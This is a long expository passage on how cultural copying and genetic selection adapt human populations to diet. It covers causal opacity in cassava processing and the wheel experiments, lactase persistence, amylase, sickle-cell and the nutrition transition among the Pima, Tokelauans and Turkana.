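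People can also accumulate small improvements. A slight change to a reasonably good bow has about an even chance of making it better, whereas a large change usually makes it worse. An animal that cannot copy starts from the same point in every generation, but a bowyer's apprentice starts from a bow that others have already improved. Small improvements can keep up with the best design if it shifts slowly, but if it shifts suddenly, the inherited design may be a poor place to start.

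Firearms created a new problem for kayak hunters in West Greenland, because a kayak veered off course while the hunter picked up a gun and aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the kayak, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Some younger hunters copied the rudder, made it badly and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment, and then found that they could shoot from their kayaks. Other hunters went on improving the resulting keel for 50 years. Developing it took about two generations and a lucky accident, even though every hunter could tell almost at once whether a new version worked.

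Finally, people can copy whoever does best. Someone whose uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, taper and sinew plaiting, even though only the plaiting makes it shoot farther. Another bow maker may combine the shape of one good bow with the plaiting of another and make a better bow than either, without inventing anything. These gains have a limit. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, a mathematical model of selective copying, the accuracy of what a population knows rises and then levels off, however many people copy.

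Copying the most successful people is also a slow way to spread a good new practice just after conditions change. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, point out that such copying has little effect while the practice is rare, because few people have seen it. Individual learning matters most at that stage. A useful response to new conditions should therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly. Until it becomes common, people may keep copying those who succeeded under the old conditions.

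### Cassava and causal opacity

People who copy a successful neighbour without knowing which details matter can end up with practices they cannot explain. A practice is *causally opaque* when its users cannot readily tell why its steps work. The best-known example comes from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which draws on Dufour's research among the Tukanoans.

Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day removing the poison from cassava. The early steps have an obvious benefit, because without them cassava is bitter and can make people violently ill. Richerson and Boyd note that too little cyanide then remains to taste, but it can still do serious harm over years. Letting the starch and fibre rest before baking removes it. Henrich argues that Tukanoan women could hardly have learned this from experience. They rarely see anyone with cyanide poisoning, because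 the processing works, and if they did, they would struggle to connect a chronic illness with a food that everyone eats every day. Henrich concludes that they keep the resting step because people tend to trust what their group does over their own judgement.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suspected the simpler reason that resting makes better bread. Dufour told them by email that the delay improves fermentation and gives the bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. Tukanoans prefer this bread, and often comment on how well a particular woman makes it. Dufour added that resting takes time but no effort. On this account, a cook who leaves the mixture standing for two days is doing what bakers do elsewhere to improve their bread.

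Dufour also described the preference as strongly cultural, so the custom may have produced the taste rather than resulted from it. Similarly, infants dislike chilli peppers, but many people learn to enjoy the burning because those around them do. Mercier and Morin therefore propose a taste test in which people from several cultures try bread made from rested and unrested cassava. If people who had never eaten cassava bread mostly preferred the rested kind, taste alone could have kept the practice going. If only Tukanoans preferred it, Henrich's explanation would still be possible.

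Mercier and Morin better explain how the resting step could have started. Copying the majority cannot make a rare step common, though it can preserve one that already is, and nobody could have seen the health benefit. But someone who accidentally left the mixture standing would have noticed a better loaf the same day. Even on this account, people would not have understood the step's effect on cyanide. Taste would be a proxy reward that happens to track safety, so the bread would be safe only until someone found a quicker way to make it sour.

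### The wheel experiments

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to separate copying from understanding in a laboratory in Lille, because this is hard to do in the field. Students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts and passed on the settings and speeds of the last two to the next student in a chain of five. The speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is when it starts. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

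In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, as the average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last. In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

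Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the Lille experiment in Lyon and found that understanding rose along with speed. They are among the researchers who think tools improve mainly because people reason about how physical objects work. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of how the Lyon study came about, criticises the Lille test for letting students answer that both wheels were equally fast, which was never correct. Students who assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often would have chosen this one a third of the time and lost those marks. The Lyon tests left the option out.

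*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster, and the written theories improved over the first four places in each chain. People with better theories also tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the test of paired wheels were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures how well people compare wheels, whereas the task had trained them to build one. If they are right, the flat scores in Lille are weak evidence that students did not understand what they were doing.

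The Gothenburg result is open to question too, since a student who has stumbled on a fast wheel can describe it, and the better theories may have resulted from the faster wheels. The students also had some understanding from the start. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin pointed out that even the Lille students avoided settings that would have slowed the wheel in both ways. Derex and colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part. Their finding still shows that a design can come close to the best possible while most of the people improving it have an incomplete theory of how it works. This probably applies even more to a bow, which has many more dimensions than the wheel.

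Part of the dispute is about words. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes argues that the technical-reasoning school has not shown how its kind of reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning applied to tools. Boyd's school defines copying by the match between two people's behaviour and says little about what happens in the copier's mind. Heyes also warns against generalising from Western participants. Children readily copy steps that have no effect, and children in Vanuatu copy them more faithfully than children in the United States.

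### Hadza bows and Fijian food taboos

In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) studied the bows that Hadza men make and use to get most of the meat in their diet. The researchers interviewed skilled bowyers about the trade-offs in bow design and compared the bowyers' beliefs with experiments and engineering research. The bowyers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow local custom. The researchers found no statistical evidence that older men knew more than younger ones, or that a few men knew much more than the rest.

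Interviews can miss knowledge that people cannot put into words. Osiurak's school describes technical reasoning as largely non-verbal, so a bowyer might feel that a limb is about to break without being able to explain why. Today's bowyers may also understand bows better or worse than the people who first improved them. Still, the study shows that a community can keep a powerful bow in use without fully understanding it, as Boyd's school predicts. But it also found a good deal of understanding, which fits the technical-reasoning school's view.

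Many of the marine species that Fijians eat contain toxins, which are especially dangerous during pregnancy. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) examined the food taboos that Fijian women follow while pregnant or breastfeeding, and how they learn them. The taboos cover the most toxic species and reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. Women in these communities share the same taboos but explain them quite differently. They learn the taboos selectively from prestigious women, including the *yalewa vuku*, or wise women, whom the study's supplement, *Adaptive Taboos*, discusses at length.

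The food taboos closely fit the idea that people copy the successful. They are harder to explain by technical reasoning, because a learner can't inspect a taboo to work out what it does, as they could with the parts of a bow. Still, women who now disagree about the reason for a rule may be repeating one that somebody originally made for a good reason. Fish poisoning usually starts within a day or so of the meal, so people could have noticed which species caused it and passed on the rule without the reason.

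Elsewhere, taboos often do harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which custom keeps pregnant women from having milk, eggs, fruit and other nutritious foods, which contributes to undernutrition. These women presumably learn the taboos from people they respect, just as women in Fiji do, so respect for the teacher cannot be what makes a taboo protective.

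### Quick harm and slow harm

A harmful practice is most likely to die out when people can see its effects. Cassava prepared without the early steps tastes bitter and makes people ill soon after they eat it, and a kayak with a badly made keel veers as soon as the hunter stops paddling. The person affected, or anyone watching, can link the problem to the practice and stop, even without knowing how the practice causes it.

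Harm is much harder to notice when it develops slowly. Suppose that one way of preparing food raises the risk of a disease over twenty years from 2.5 to 5 per cent, and that half of the 200 adults in a village use it. On average, five of them will fall ill, compared with two or three of the 100 who prepare their food safely. But numbers this small vary by chance, and nearly a quarter of the time the safe group will have at least as many cases as the other. The villagers would also have to remember for two decades who had used which method. With 10,000 people in each group, there would be about 500 cases against 250, which would be easy to notice, but nobody in a village knows that many people.

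Copying successful people can even favour harmful practices. A Congolese family that soaks its cassava for less time when traders are buying gets money sooner, and its neighbours notice this well before any damage appears. Smokers can also look healthy and successful for decades.

A hidden harm can still affect which practices spread. If parents who rest their cassava raise more surviving children, and those children cook as their parents did, the practice becomes more common even though nobody knows why it helps. But a custom that spreads only this way spreads about as slowly as a gene. The harm also has to reduce survival or reproduction, which much of the damage from sugar does not. People can correct a hidden hazard sooner if it happens to coincide with something they notice quickly, such as a taste, or if someone counts cases across many villages, as doctors eventually did with konzo.

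## How genes respond to diets that people created

Dairy farming is one of Laland and Brown's main examples of genes changing where culture has not solved a problem. Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to measure how quickly such changes happen and estimate the harm involved.

### How some adults came to digest milk

The gut cannot absorb lactose, the main sugar in milk, until an enzyme called lactase splits it into glucose and galactose. Babies make plenty of lactase, but in most people production falls sharply after weaning. Lactose then reaches the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it, sometimes causing wind, cramps and diarrhoea. According to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance*, nearly 35 per cent of the world's people keep making lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence.

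The genetic variants behind the trait leave the enzyme itself unchanged. They lie in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene that controls how active the gene is. In Europeans, a single letter at position −13,910 has changed from C to T. One copy is enough to keep the gene switched on, so the variant is dominant. *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles and the complex effects of recombination* counts at least five independent variants in the same enhancer, and *The Genetic Variation of Lactase Persistence Alleles in Sudan and South Sudan* gives their main locations:

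| Variant | Where people carry it |
|---|---|
| −13,910*T | Europe, and places that share ancestry with it |
| −13,915*G | Saudi Arabia |
| −13,907*G | Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia |
| −14,009*G | Arab groups in Africa |
| −14,010*C | Kenya and Tanzania |

Chance alone is unlikely to have made lactase persistence common among several unrelated herding peoples. The main Arabian variant makes up about half of the gene copies in Saudis and Emiratis, and *The genomic history of the Middle East* found strong evidence of selection for it. O'Brien and Laland (2012), in *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture*, suggest that it spread after people domesticated the Arabian camel.

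Dairy farming spread before the genes that let adults digest milk, according to a comparison of cultures by Clare Holden and Ruth Mace that Laland and Brown cite. Ancient DNA supports this. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the European variant for lactase persistence was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. Milk fats appear in pottery from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, but the earliest known person with the variant lived around 4700 to 4600 BC. The variant did not become common until about 2000 BC, so for more than four thousand years people used milk that most adults could not fully digest.

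### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Suppose the variant makes up a share p of all the copies of the gene in a population, and the other version makes up q = 1 − p. If persistent people leave 1 + s surviving children for every one that other people leave, the variant's share in the next generation is

p′ = p(1 + s) ÷ (1 + s(1 − q²)).

The bottom line is the average success of the whole population, because q² is the share of people with no copy of the variant. With p at 1 per cent and s at 4 per cent, one generation raises p only to 1.04 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives these times, at 28 years a generation:

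| Advantage of persistence (s) | Generations from 1% to 10% | Generations from 10% to 50% | Total in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 126 | 156 | 7,900 |
| 4% | 64 | 79 | 4,000 |
| 9% | 29 | 36 | 1,800 |

When p reaches 50 per cent, three-quarters of people are persistent. After that, p rises slowly because most of the remaining copies of the old version are in people who also have the new one and so suffer no disadvantage. With a 4 per cent advantage, going from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 260 more generations.

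O'Brien and Laland cite an estimate that the lactase persistence variant gave an advantage of 9 to 19 per cent in a Scandinavian population, based on the DNA of living people. Studies of ancient DNA have mostly produced lower figures. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.9 per cent. The estimates come from different models, so any comparison is rough, but 1.9 per cent is too low for the places where persistence is most common. *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?* (Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues, 2020) reports the variant in 1.2 per cent of the gene copies sampled from Europeans who lived 5,000 to 4,000 years ago. An advantage of 2 per cent would have raised that frequency to about 19 per cent today, but in the British Isles it is 75 per cent. Either the advantage there was above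 5 per cent or migrants brought the variant with them.

The calculation also assumes that everyone drinks milk. O'Brien and Laland describe a 1989 model by Marcus Feldman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza in which milk drinking is a custom that children may or may not take up. If many children of milk drinkers did not drink milk, the variant could spread only under unrealistically strong selection. A custom must therefore last for hundreds of generations to produce a genetic response.

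### Famine, disease and the amount of milk

The usual explanation for the variant's success was that people who could digest milk drank more of it and were better fed. If so, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested this with 6,899 residues of animal fat from ancient pots at 554 sites. Carbon isotopes distinguish milk fat from body fat, so they could estimate how heavily people in each region and period relied on milk. They then used ancient DNA to model the variant's spread, assuming that the strength of selection varied with milk use. This model fitted no better than one with equal selection everywhere, although simulations showed that the method could have detected a link.

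They also examined about 337,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Cow's milk was the main milk used by 92 per cent of those without the variant and 93 per cent of those with it. The two groups hardly differed in mortality, number of children, bone density or vitamin D. Most people who lack the variant can evidently drink milk without much trouble, at least in modern Britain.

Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that milk was dangerous only to people who were already weak. In their crisis mechanism, farmers whose crops had failed drank fresh milk, and the resulting diarrhoea killed some of the malnourished. In their chronic mechanism, crowding and contact with animals spread infections, and milk made the fluid loss worse. They used swings in population size as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for infection, and estimated both from more than 110,000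 radiocarbon dates. The ancient DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

Those large ratios show only that the two models fit the data better than constant selection. A model based on sunlight did too, which fits an older theory that milk helped northerners absorb calcium. But sunlight varies with latitude, and so with the routes by which people migrated, so migration might explain that result instead. Swings in population are only an indirect sign of famine, since war or migration could also cause them. The Biobank results rule out a large everyday disadvantage today, but they cannot show how milk affected starving children in the past.

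Segurel and colleagues had already pointed out that hungry animals stop giving milk, which is a problem for any explanation based on famine. The crisis mechanism works best where crops fail but pasture survives.

### Calories, linked genes and ancestry

In *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, Curtis (2023) objects that Evershed and colleagues overlooked the energy in lactose. A litre of cow's milk has 297 calories in fat, 212 in lactose and 128 in protein. Counting only fat and lactose, Curtis calculates that lactase-persistent people could get up to 70 per cent more energy than non-persistent people from the same milk. Including protein reduces the gain to 50 per cent. If gut bacteria recover half the energy in undigested lactose, the gain is about 20 per cent, which could still determine who survives a famine. Since this advantage would also matter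 most when food was short, we cannot use the link with population swings to distinguish Curtis's explanation from the crisis mechanism.

Irving-Pease and colleagues question this link. They found that the lactase variant began to spread about 6,000 years ago, but that many variants close to it on the chromosome began to spread earlier. One of these affects how the body uses energy and began to spread about 12,000 years ago, before farming reached Europe. People usually inherit it together with the lactase variant. Selection for this earlier variant, perhaps during famines, could therefore have made the lactase variant more common too and produced the pattern that Evershed and colleagues found.

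In South Asia, which produces more milk than any other region, migration explains most of the variant's distribution. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, analysed about 8,000 genomes and found that herders from the Eurasian steppe brought the variant there. About 45 per cent of people in northern India and Pakistan are lactase persistent, compared with fewer than 7 per cent in southern India. Their share of steppe ancestry predicts these rates almost exactly. The exceptions are the only two herding groups in the sample, the Toda of southern India and the Gujjar of Pakistan, who are about 90 per cent persistent. Selection evidently acted on these herders but had little effect on their neighbours, many of whom also consume dairy products. A high frequency of the variant in one place is therefore weak evidence that selection acted there.

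### Herders who ferment their milk

Herders in Central Asia and Mongolia rely heavily on milk for food, and Mongols get about 35 per cent of their energy from it in summer. Yet when Segurel and colleagues tested 527 herders from the region, only about 12 per cent were lactase persistent, meaning that they still produced the enzyme that digests milk sugar as adults. This was a smaller share than among local farmers. The genetic variant for persistence has been present in the region since the Bronze Age and has stayed at around 5 per cent of gene copies since the Iron Age. With a selective advantage of 4 per cent, it would have reached 51 per cent by now.

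These herders almost never drink raw milk. They add a little heated milk to tea and turn most of the rest into yoghurt, curd, butter or *kumis*, a mildly alcoholic drink made from mare's milk. Bacteria consume part of the lactose during fermentation and keep breaking it down in the gut, so yoghurt and kefir cause 60 to 80 per cent fewer symptoms than fresh milk. The herder loses only the energy in the lactose and still gets the fat, protein and calcium, so on Curtis's account lactase persistence would still give some advantage.

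In the recursion, a custom that removes a share b of the disadvantage reduces s to s × (1 − b). If fermentation removes 80 per cent of a 4 per cent disadvantage, selection at the remaining 0.8 per cent would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, to raise the variant from 1 to 50 per cent. People have kept cattle for only about half that time. An effective custom can therefore leave a population's genes almost unchanged, as Laland and Brown would expect. The low rate of lactase persistence among Central Asian herders is a sign of successful adaptation to milk rather than of lag.

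Europeans evolved the ability to digest lactose as adults even though they were making cheese, which has less lactose than fresh milk, 7,000 years ago. Segurel and colleagues suggest that this may be because cattle supplied more milk than sheep, goats or horses, or because some peoples preferred their milk fresh. They also consider whether newcomers from the east, whose ancestors had taken up herding only recently, replaced many of the people in Central Asia who had this ability.

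Another possibility is that the European remedy failed in bad years. Mark Thomas, one of Evershed's colleagues, said in the University of Bristol statement *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* (2022) that people whose crops had failed would have drunk unfermented milk "exactly when they shouldn't". Hunger similarly leads families in the Congo to soak cassava for less time. If Thomas is right, selection for lactose tolerance could have been strong in bad years even if the remedy worked in most years.

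### Amylase and the origins of a starchy diet

Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that begins to break starch into sugar. People have different numbers of copies of the amylase gene *AMY1*, and those with more copies generally make more of the enzyme. In 2007 George Perry and colleagues reported that 70 per cent of people from populations with starchy diets had at least six copies, compared with 37 per cent of people from populations that ate little starch. Textbooks often present *AMY1* alongside lactase as a case in which farming changed a gene for digestion.

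The extra amylase gene copies are much older than farming. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals*, which examined 480 genomes in 2016, found signs that selection had made multiple copies universal early in the human lineage. Genome studies in 2024 dated the duplications, and *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 800,000 to 200,000 years ago for the first one. Wheat and rice cannot explain that timing, but wild tubers might, as might cooking at the later end of the range.

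Farming may still have made high copy numbers more common. *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus* (2024) estimated copy numbers in 533 ancient people from West Eurasia. Hunter-gatherers tended to have fewer copies than Europeans from the Bronze Age onwards, but some groups were small and not all the differences were statistically significant. But *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* (2026) found about nine and ten copies in two ancient people from Japan, and concluded that high numbers were present there before rice farming spread. A European hunter-gatherer from before farming had about five.

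Copy number can also fall. In north-eastern Siberia, where people traditionally ate little starch, many have lost a related amylase gene and have few copies of *AMY1*. Perry's comparison of living populations could not show whether farmers had gained copies, populations that ate little starch had lost them, or the differences were older than farming.

When farmers began to eat more starch, useful versions of the amylase gene already existed, and some were common. The variant that helps adults digest milk was at first so rare that it took thousands of years to spread to many people. The speed of a genetic response, and therefore the length of any adaptive lag, depends partly on which variants a population has inherited and how common they are.

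### Yams, malaria and the sickle-cell variant

Farming can also change selection through disease. For several thousand years, speakers of Kwa languages in West Africa have cleared forest to grow yams. O'Brien and Laland explain that rain collects in the clearings, forming sunlit pools where the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* breeds. More mosquitoes meant more malaria, which strengthened selection for a variant of the gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The variant is less common among neighbouring Kwa speakers who farm differently. *Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* adds that the immediate cause is the standing water, which also depends on rainfall and flooding that the farmers cannot control.

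A person with one copy of the variant is partly protected, because infected red blood cells become stiff and sickle-shaped and the spleen removes them along with the parasite. A person with two copies has sickle-cell disease, in which stiff cells block small blood vessels. It is often fatal in early childhood without treatment. Selection therefore cannot make the variant universal. If malaria costs people with no copy a share s of their surviving children, and sickle-cell disease costs people with two copies a share t, the variant settles at a frequency of

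q = s ÷ (s + t).

Suppose that, without medicine, nobody with two copies lives to have children, so t = 1. The variant then settles at 10 per cent if malaria kills 11 per cent of children who have no copy. Of every 100 babies, 81 have no copy, 18 have one and 1 has two. Malaria kills about nine of the 81, and sickle-cell disease kills the one with two copies, making ten deaths in all. Without the variant, malaria would have killed 11, so adapting as far as this variant allows has saved one child in a hundred.

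The variant also continues to cause harm after a population is no longer exposed to malaria. O'Brien and Laland compare Curaçao, a malaria-free island to which Dutch settlers brought enslaved West Africans about three centuries ago, with the nearby malarial mainland. By the 1960s the variant's frequency was 6.5 per cent on the island and 18.5 per cent on the mainland. They take this as clear evidence that selection had turned against the variant, though differences in ancestry could account for part of the gap. Some people on Curaçao still had the variant after about ten generations without any benefit from it.

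O'Brien and Laland also hypothesize that farmers switched to yams from other crops because compounds in yams relieve sickle-cell pain. If they are right, a cultural change eased a problem caused by a genetic adaptation. But a crop can spread for many simpler reasons.

### The pace of recent selection

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for genetic variants that had become steadily more or less common in 15,836 ancient people, after allowing for migration and chance. They found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection, compared with 21 in the largest earlier count. Of 38 earlier findings outside a group of immune genes, 20 did not hold up, mostly because the older methods had mistaken the effects of migration for selection. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient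 DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) studied 7,244 people from several continents and found 31 signals of selection.

Selection since farming began has thus been common, as Laland and Brown argued, but most of it has been weak. The median strength of selection in Akbari and colleagues' list is 0.86 per cent. In their model, a variant under selection of that strength would rise in frequency from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent over 10,000 years, and by about a third of a percentage point over the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began.

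Traits that depend on many genes have changed slowly too. Akbari and colleagues added up the variants that predict body fat today and found that the combined score had fallen by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. That is 0.003 standard deviations a generation, less than a tenth of the 0.04 that Laland and Brown's calculation implies. The units differ somewhat, because a genetic score captures only part of a trait, and the average may hide faster changes that later reversed. Of the scores Akbari and colleagues highlight, the one for lighter skin changed fastest, but by only about 0.005 standard deviations a generation.

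Selection sometimes reversed direction. A variant that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent, perhaps as different diseases became common. Selection can also make people less suited to their food. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which wheat damages the gut, rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent during the past 4,000 years, even though wheat was already a staple across much of the region. Akbari and colleagues suspect that the variant protected people against some infection.

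Even where genes do repair a harm, they usually take millennia, and the repair consists of deaths and lost births among people without the useful variant. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1957 how many such losses a genetic change requires. For a dominant variant that rises from a frequency of p₀ to p₁, the total is roughly

ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)

times the number of people born in one generation. For a rise from 1 to 50 per cent, this is ln 50, or about 3.9. In a district with 1,000 births a generation, about 3,900 people would die young or never be born because some of their neighbours could digest milk and they or their parents could not. Stronger selection does not reduce that number. It only fits the losses into fewer generations, about 65 with an advantage of 9 per cent instead of about 280 with an advantage of 2 per cent.

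## How traditional diets gave way to industrial food

Dairy farming populations took thousands of years to adapt genetically to milk. People who eat industrial food have had a few generations at most to adapt to it, and some have had less than one. Nutrition researchers call the shift from traditional diets to refined, energy-dense and factory-made food the *nutrition transition*. Because the shift is so recent, they can compare living relatives who eat the old diet with those who eat the new one.

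### Popkin's five patterns

The American nutrition researcher Barry Popkin introduced the idea in 1993. *Explaining socioeconomic inequality in food consumption patterns*, a study of South African households, lists Popkin's five patterns of diet and lifestyle:

1. Hunting and gathering.
2. Early farming, with heavy labour and periods of famine.
3. Receding famine, as farming industrialises and incomes rise.
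4. Diets high in calories, sugar, animal fat and processed food, combined with little physical activity.
5. Healthier diets and more active lives.

*Street Food in Maputo, Mozambique* places Mozambique between the third and fourth patterns because vendors there sell home-made dishes alongside industrial products. Hunger can persist after obesity becomes common. *The Nutrition Transition and the Double Burden of Malnutrition* describes African countries with many stunted children and many obese adults. The fifth pattern is the kind of repair that Laland and Brown expect, but far fewer people have reached it than have reached the fourth.

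Falling prices were a major reason the fourth pattern spread. Adam Drewnowski and Popkin compared national diets in 1962 and 1990 and found that fatty diets had reached much poorer countries, largely because vegetable oil had become cheap. China entered the transition at a lower national income than the United States or Western Europe had, and *Food consumption trends and drivers* reports that Chinese diets seemed to be changing fastest among poorer people. Trade brought in foods from industrialised countries, and advertising and new shops helped to sell them. In much of Latin America, supermarkets' share of food sales rose from 10–20 per cent to 50–60 per cent during the 1990s, according to Thomas Reardon and Julio Berdegué.

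City work increased the demand for packaged food, because wage earners have cash but less time, and packaged food needs no grinding, soaking or fire. Lindsey Smith, Shu Wen Ng and Popkin found that the share of American women who cooked on a given day fell from 92 per cent in the mid-1960s to 68 per cent in 2007–08. When parents lack the time to cook, their children have little to copy and may not learn how. *Feeding the world healthily* predicts that the change in diet will not reverse, because people who move to cities come to depend on long supply chains.

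### The Pima and the Tokelauans

The Pima of southern Arizona used to eat wheat, maize, beans, cactus fruit, game and fish. *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations* describes how settlers diverted the Pima's water, leaving them to rely on shop food and government rations of sugar, white flour and lard. Two surveys in the early 1900s found some obese older people but no diabetes. Less than 1 per cent of adults had diabetes in 1940, 4 per cent in 1955, 30 per cent in 1963 and 38 per cent in 2006. More thorough testing may explain part of the rise between 1955 and 1963. During those years the Pima ate more calories than most Americans but got only 24 per cent of them from fat, so fat alone cannot explain the rise in diabetes.

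Pima related to those in Arizona live in the mountains of north-western Mexico. They ate less processed food and were more active than the Arizona Pima, and only 6.9 per cent of them had diabetes, according to ICT's *Mexico vs Arizona Pima Indians*. *Effects of traditional and western environments on prevalence of type 2 diabetes* (2006) used DNA tests to establish that the two groups were genetically similar.

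The comparison cannot separate the effects of diet from those of physical activity, or either from the poverty and upheaval that followed the loss of the water. The two groups also separated 700 to 1,000 years ago (*Effects of a traditional lifestyle on obesity in Pima Indians*, 1994), so some genetic differences may remain. Chaudhari, Begay and Schulz (2013) found that the Mexican Pima still lived mainly by subsistence farming after 15 years of change, but with smaller gardens and fewer crops. *Prevalence of overweight, obesity and central obesity and factors associated with BMI* cites a 64 per cent rate of overweight and obesity among the Pima of Sonora, not far below the Mexican average of 75 per cent.

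Esparza-Romero, Valencia and colleagues, in *Environmentally driven increases in type 2 diabetes and obesity*, followed the Mexican Pima and their non-Pima neighbours over the same 15 years. Life became more modern for both groups, and diabetes and obesity increased in the area. Following one place over time avoids some of the problems of comparing two countries, and including the neighbours helps show how much depends on Pima ancestry.

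After a hurricane struck Tokelau, a group of three Pacific atolls, in 1966, the New Zealand government helped many islanders to resettle in New Zealand. Ian Prior and colleagues compared those who left with those who stayed. On the atolls, people ate mostly coconut, fish and breadfruit. In New Zealand they ate less coconut, and therefore less saturated fat, but more meat, bread and sugar. By the early 1980s about 11 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women in New Zealand had diabetes, compared with 7 and 14 per cent on the atolls.

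Migrants may differ from people who stay at home, but Prior's team could check for this because it had examined many of them before they left. A harder problem is that life on the atolls was changing too, as ships brought more flour and sugar. Diabetes among the men there had roughly doubled since the late 1960s, so the gap between migrants and those who stayed probably understates the effect of the new diet and way of life.

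### Turkana herders who move to town

Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, compared 1,226 Turkana adults in Kenya. Some still herded animals in the desert and got 62 per cent of their calories from milk. Others lived in the same remote area but made charcoal or baskets to sell, or kept animals for trade. A third group had moved to towns in central Kenya. The researchers measured ten indicators of heart and metabolic health, including blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height), and counted how many exceeded clinical warning levels.

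| Group | People who often use sugar | Indicators above warning levels |
|---|---|---|
| Herders | 3–4% | 4.0% |
| Rural non-herders | 38–47% | 6.8% |
| Town dwellers | 95% | 13.4% |
| United States adults | – | 38.8% |

None of the herders was obese. The rural non-herders ate much more bought food but did not differ from the herders on any single health indicator. Lea and colleagues suggest that health suffers only once a way of life has changed past some threshold. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only about 200 herders and the two rural groups did differ on the combined health measure.

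When the researchers took into account all the factors they had identified, the gap between town and country shrank by 80 per cent for BMI and 91 per cent for waist size. Refined carbohydrates and cooking fat explained some of the gap, but population density, type of job and other signs of town life generally explained more. Crowding does not itself make anyone fat, so these signs probably stand in for things the researchers did not measure, such as total calories, physical activity and stress. Rural Turkana typically ate one meal a day, and town dwellers two or three.

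People who choose to move to town may differ from those who stay, and the researchers saw each person only once, though they did learn where each had been born. Adults born in densely populated places had worse health wherever they lived later. But people who moved from the country to town did no worse than the separate effects of birthplace and adult home would predict. This counts against the idea that childhood scarcity prepares the body for scarcity and makes later plenty especially harmful.

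Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, studied 3,692 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. In both populations, local infrastructure and household possessions predicted health better than diet did. But diet was harder to measure, because people had to recall what they usually ate, while an interviewer can easily record whether a house has electricity. Electricity may also be a sign that a family has long had access to shops.

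The Turkana diet differs greatly from what hunter-gatherers ate, since herding is only a few thousand years old in the region. Yet herders and small-scale farmers seem to have hearts as healthy as those of living hunter-gatherers. People have evidently changed their food supply substantially without causing heart disease, so the problem with industrial food is more specific than its difference from Stone Age diets.

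### A genetic test of mismatch

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, propose using such populations to test mismatch directly. They count a disease as a mismatch only if it is more common or severe in the new environment, some feature of that environment accounts for the difference, and a biological mechanism links that feature to the disease. At the genetic level, they look for a variant that past selection favoured and that helps people in the old environment but harms them in the new one.

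In its simplest form, the test fits an equation to data on people of similar ancestry:

risk = a + b × G + c × E + d × G × E.

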